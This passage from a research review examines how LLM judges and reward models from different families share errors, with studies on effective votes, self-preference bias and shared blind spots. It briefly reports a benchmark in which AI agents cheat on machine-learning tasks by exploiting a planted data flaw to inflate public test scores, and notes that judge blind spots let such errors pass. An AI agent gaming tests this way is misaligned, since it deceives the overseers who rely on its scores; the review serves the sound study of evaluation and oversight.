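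Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when the two had made less similar errors beforehand, even after correcting for the gap in their accuracy (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.35). They attribute this to complementary knowledge, since the smaller model can teach only what the larger one doesn't already know. However, the larger model learned by imitating labels rather than by searching for responses that would score well.

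Such differences may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among instruction-tuned models than among pretrained ones. Fine-tuning may therefore add to any similarity that comes from the models' pretraining text.

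### Many judges, few independent opinions

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much independence a developer gets by combining families. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided how they were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and found an average correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

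effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

which gives 2.2 for this panel. As with ensembles of reward models, adding members has a limit, here 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.46.

Two judges from the same family had a correlation only about 0.05 higher than two from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes. On RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses, the family difference was larger, at 0.11. These comparisons include only two same-family pairs, so they give a poor estimate of how much family matters. They are stronger evidence that different families fail on many of the same items. Ambiguous items explain some of this, but even on items where at least 80%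 of human annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 effective votes.

A different kind of model doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decision models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text, and in that respect they resemble reward models. All the models graded essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria.

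The researchers picked 84 items on which each decision model was most confident and wrong, then counted how often the three judges gave the same wrong grade. To estimate how often this would happen if errors were independent, they used each judge's rate of giving that grade on other items with the same criterion and human label.

| Decision model | Judges' verdicts repeating its error | Expected if errors were independent |
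|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

Because of this overlap, passing a decision model's uncertain cases to one of these judges improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. More expensive models from the same three companies also made most of the same errors.

An "error" here means disagreement with human raters, who sometimes disagreed with one another. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that were missing from the written criteria, in which case every judge would miss those conventions for the same reason. Rao and Callison-Burch can't separate these explanations for shared errors from similarities in the models' training.

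### Quality or favoritism

A judge that often picks its own response may be biased, or its response may be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem with the same function σ that reward models use:

P(judge picks its own response) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is the true difference in quality and b is the judge's bias. A judge that picks its own response 60% of the time could have δ = 0.4 and no bias, or b = 0.4 and no advantage in quality. Both cases give the same win rate, so the researchers subtracted the win rate that a panel of three other models assigned.

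Qwen2.5-72B, for example, preferred its own responses to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while the panel preferred Qwen's in 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own responses. The much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its responses by 41.7 points. These estimates depend on the panel, which matched human choices in 74 of 100 comparisons. If the panel and the judge share an error, the method treats the resulting preference as a real difference in quality.

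Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) add another control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, because a judge that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging other models' answers to it. They compared how often a judge chose its own inferior answer over a better one with how often it chose another model's inferior answer to the same question. The next table gives the average probabilities for some of their judges on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

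| Judge | Chooses its own wrong answer | Chooses another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 43.2% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% |

Across all the experiments, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. Some large models still favored their own wrong answers, although the two largest differences in the table come from only 50 to 58 questions each.

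A study of favoritism would subtract the probabilities in the last column as a baseline, but in reward modeling they are part of the danger. A judge that accepts any plausible answer to a question it can't solve doesn't favor the policy's answers over other models' answers. However, if the judge was initialized from the policy's checkpoint, the questions it can't solve will tend to be those the policy gets wrong. A study can therefore find no self-preference even when shared blind spots are common.

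Results are mixed on whether LLM judges favor related models. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), which also controlled for quality, found no significant self-preference among ten newer judges.

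Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks and checked whether AI judges were biased for or against agents from their own model family. The agents could raise a public test score by exploiting a planted flaw in the data, but the improvement disappeared on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 runs, some by agents from their own families. For agents from neither family, the GPT judge reported cheating 4.7 percentage points more often than the Claude judge. The researchers used this gap as a baseline and measured how it changed when the agents came from one of the judges' families.

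The changes were −0.82 points for Claude agents (95% interval −4.16 to +2.50) and +2.51 points for the GPT agent (−0.14 to +4.88). Both intervals include zero, so neither change is significant, though the change for the GPT agent comes close. Both figures are the Claude judge's rate minus the GPT judge's, so both point toward slight leniency despite their opposite signs. GLM-5.2, a judge from a third family, agreed with the GPT judge on 96.4% of runs and with the Claude judge on 93.5%.

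This is good evidence against a large family bias in this task, but weak evidence about shared blind spots, because the judges saw the scores on hidden data, which can expose cheating regardless of what a judge knows. Agreement between families also doesn't prove that the judges are right. In a small human audit focused on difficult cases, the Claude and GPT judges' joint verdict matched the human label in only 18 of 23 cases.

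### From finished models to reward models

These surveys mostly test finished models on answering questions or judging a fixed set of responses. They can show that a reward model from another family would probably start with many of the policy's misconceptions, but not how those errors would affect training. Optimization can make the errors a reward model accepts more common and, as in Zhou's self-play experiments, more persuasive even to judges from other families. A low error correlation before training therefore does not guarantee a low false acceptance rate afterward.

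The surveys also don't control for ancestry. Models from different families may have learned from much of the same text, or from each other. *Preference Leakage* (2025) counts two models as related if they are the same model, if they belong to the same family, or if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs. Perplexity's Decider, for example, is a fine-tuned Qwen model, and some of its training labels came from an OpenAI model closely related to one of the judges it was compared with. The experiment with five T5 pretraining runs controlled for ancestry much better.

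Most of these measurements concern the answers a model gives, whereas a reward model gives scores after preference training. Kim and colleagues' third dataset is somewhat closer to that case, because 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions on a scale of 1 to 10. They subtracted human ratings from each model's ratings and correlated the differences across models. The correlation was about 0.65 for models from different companies, and coming from the same company added only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. But these models were following written instructions rather than scoring after preference training. Preference training could make two reward models' errors more alike by teaching both the biases of the same labelers, or less alike if their developers used different data.
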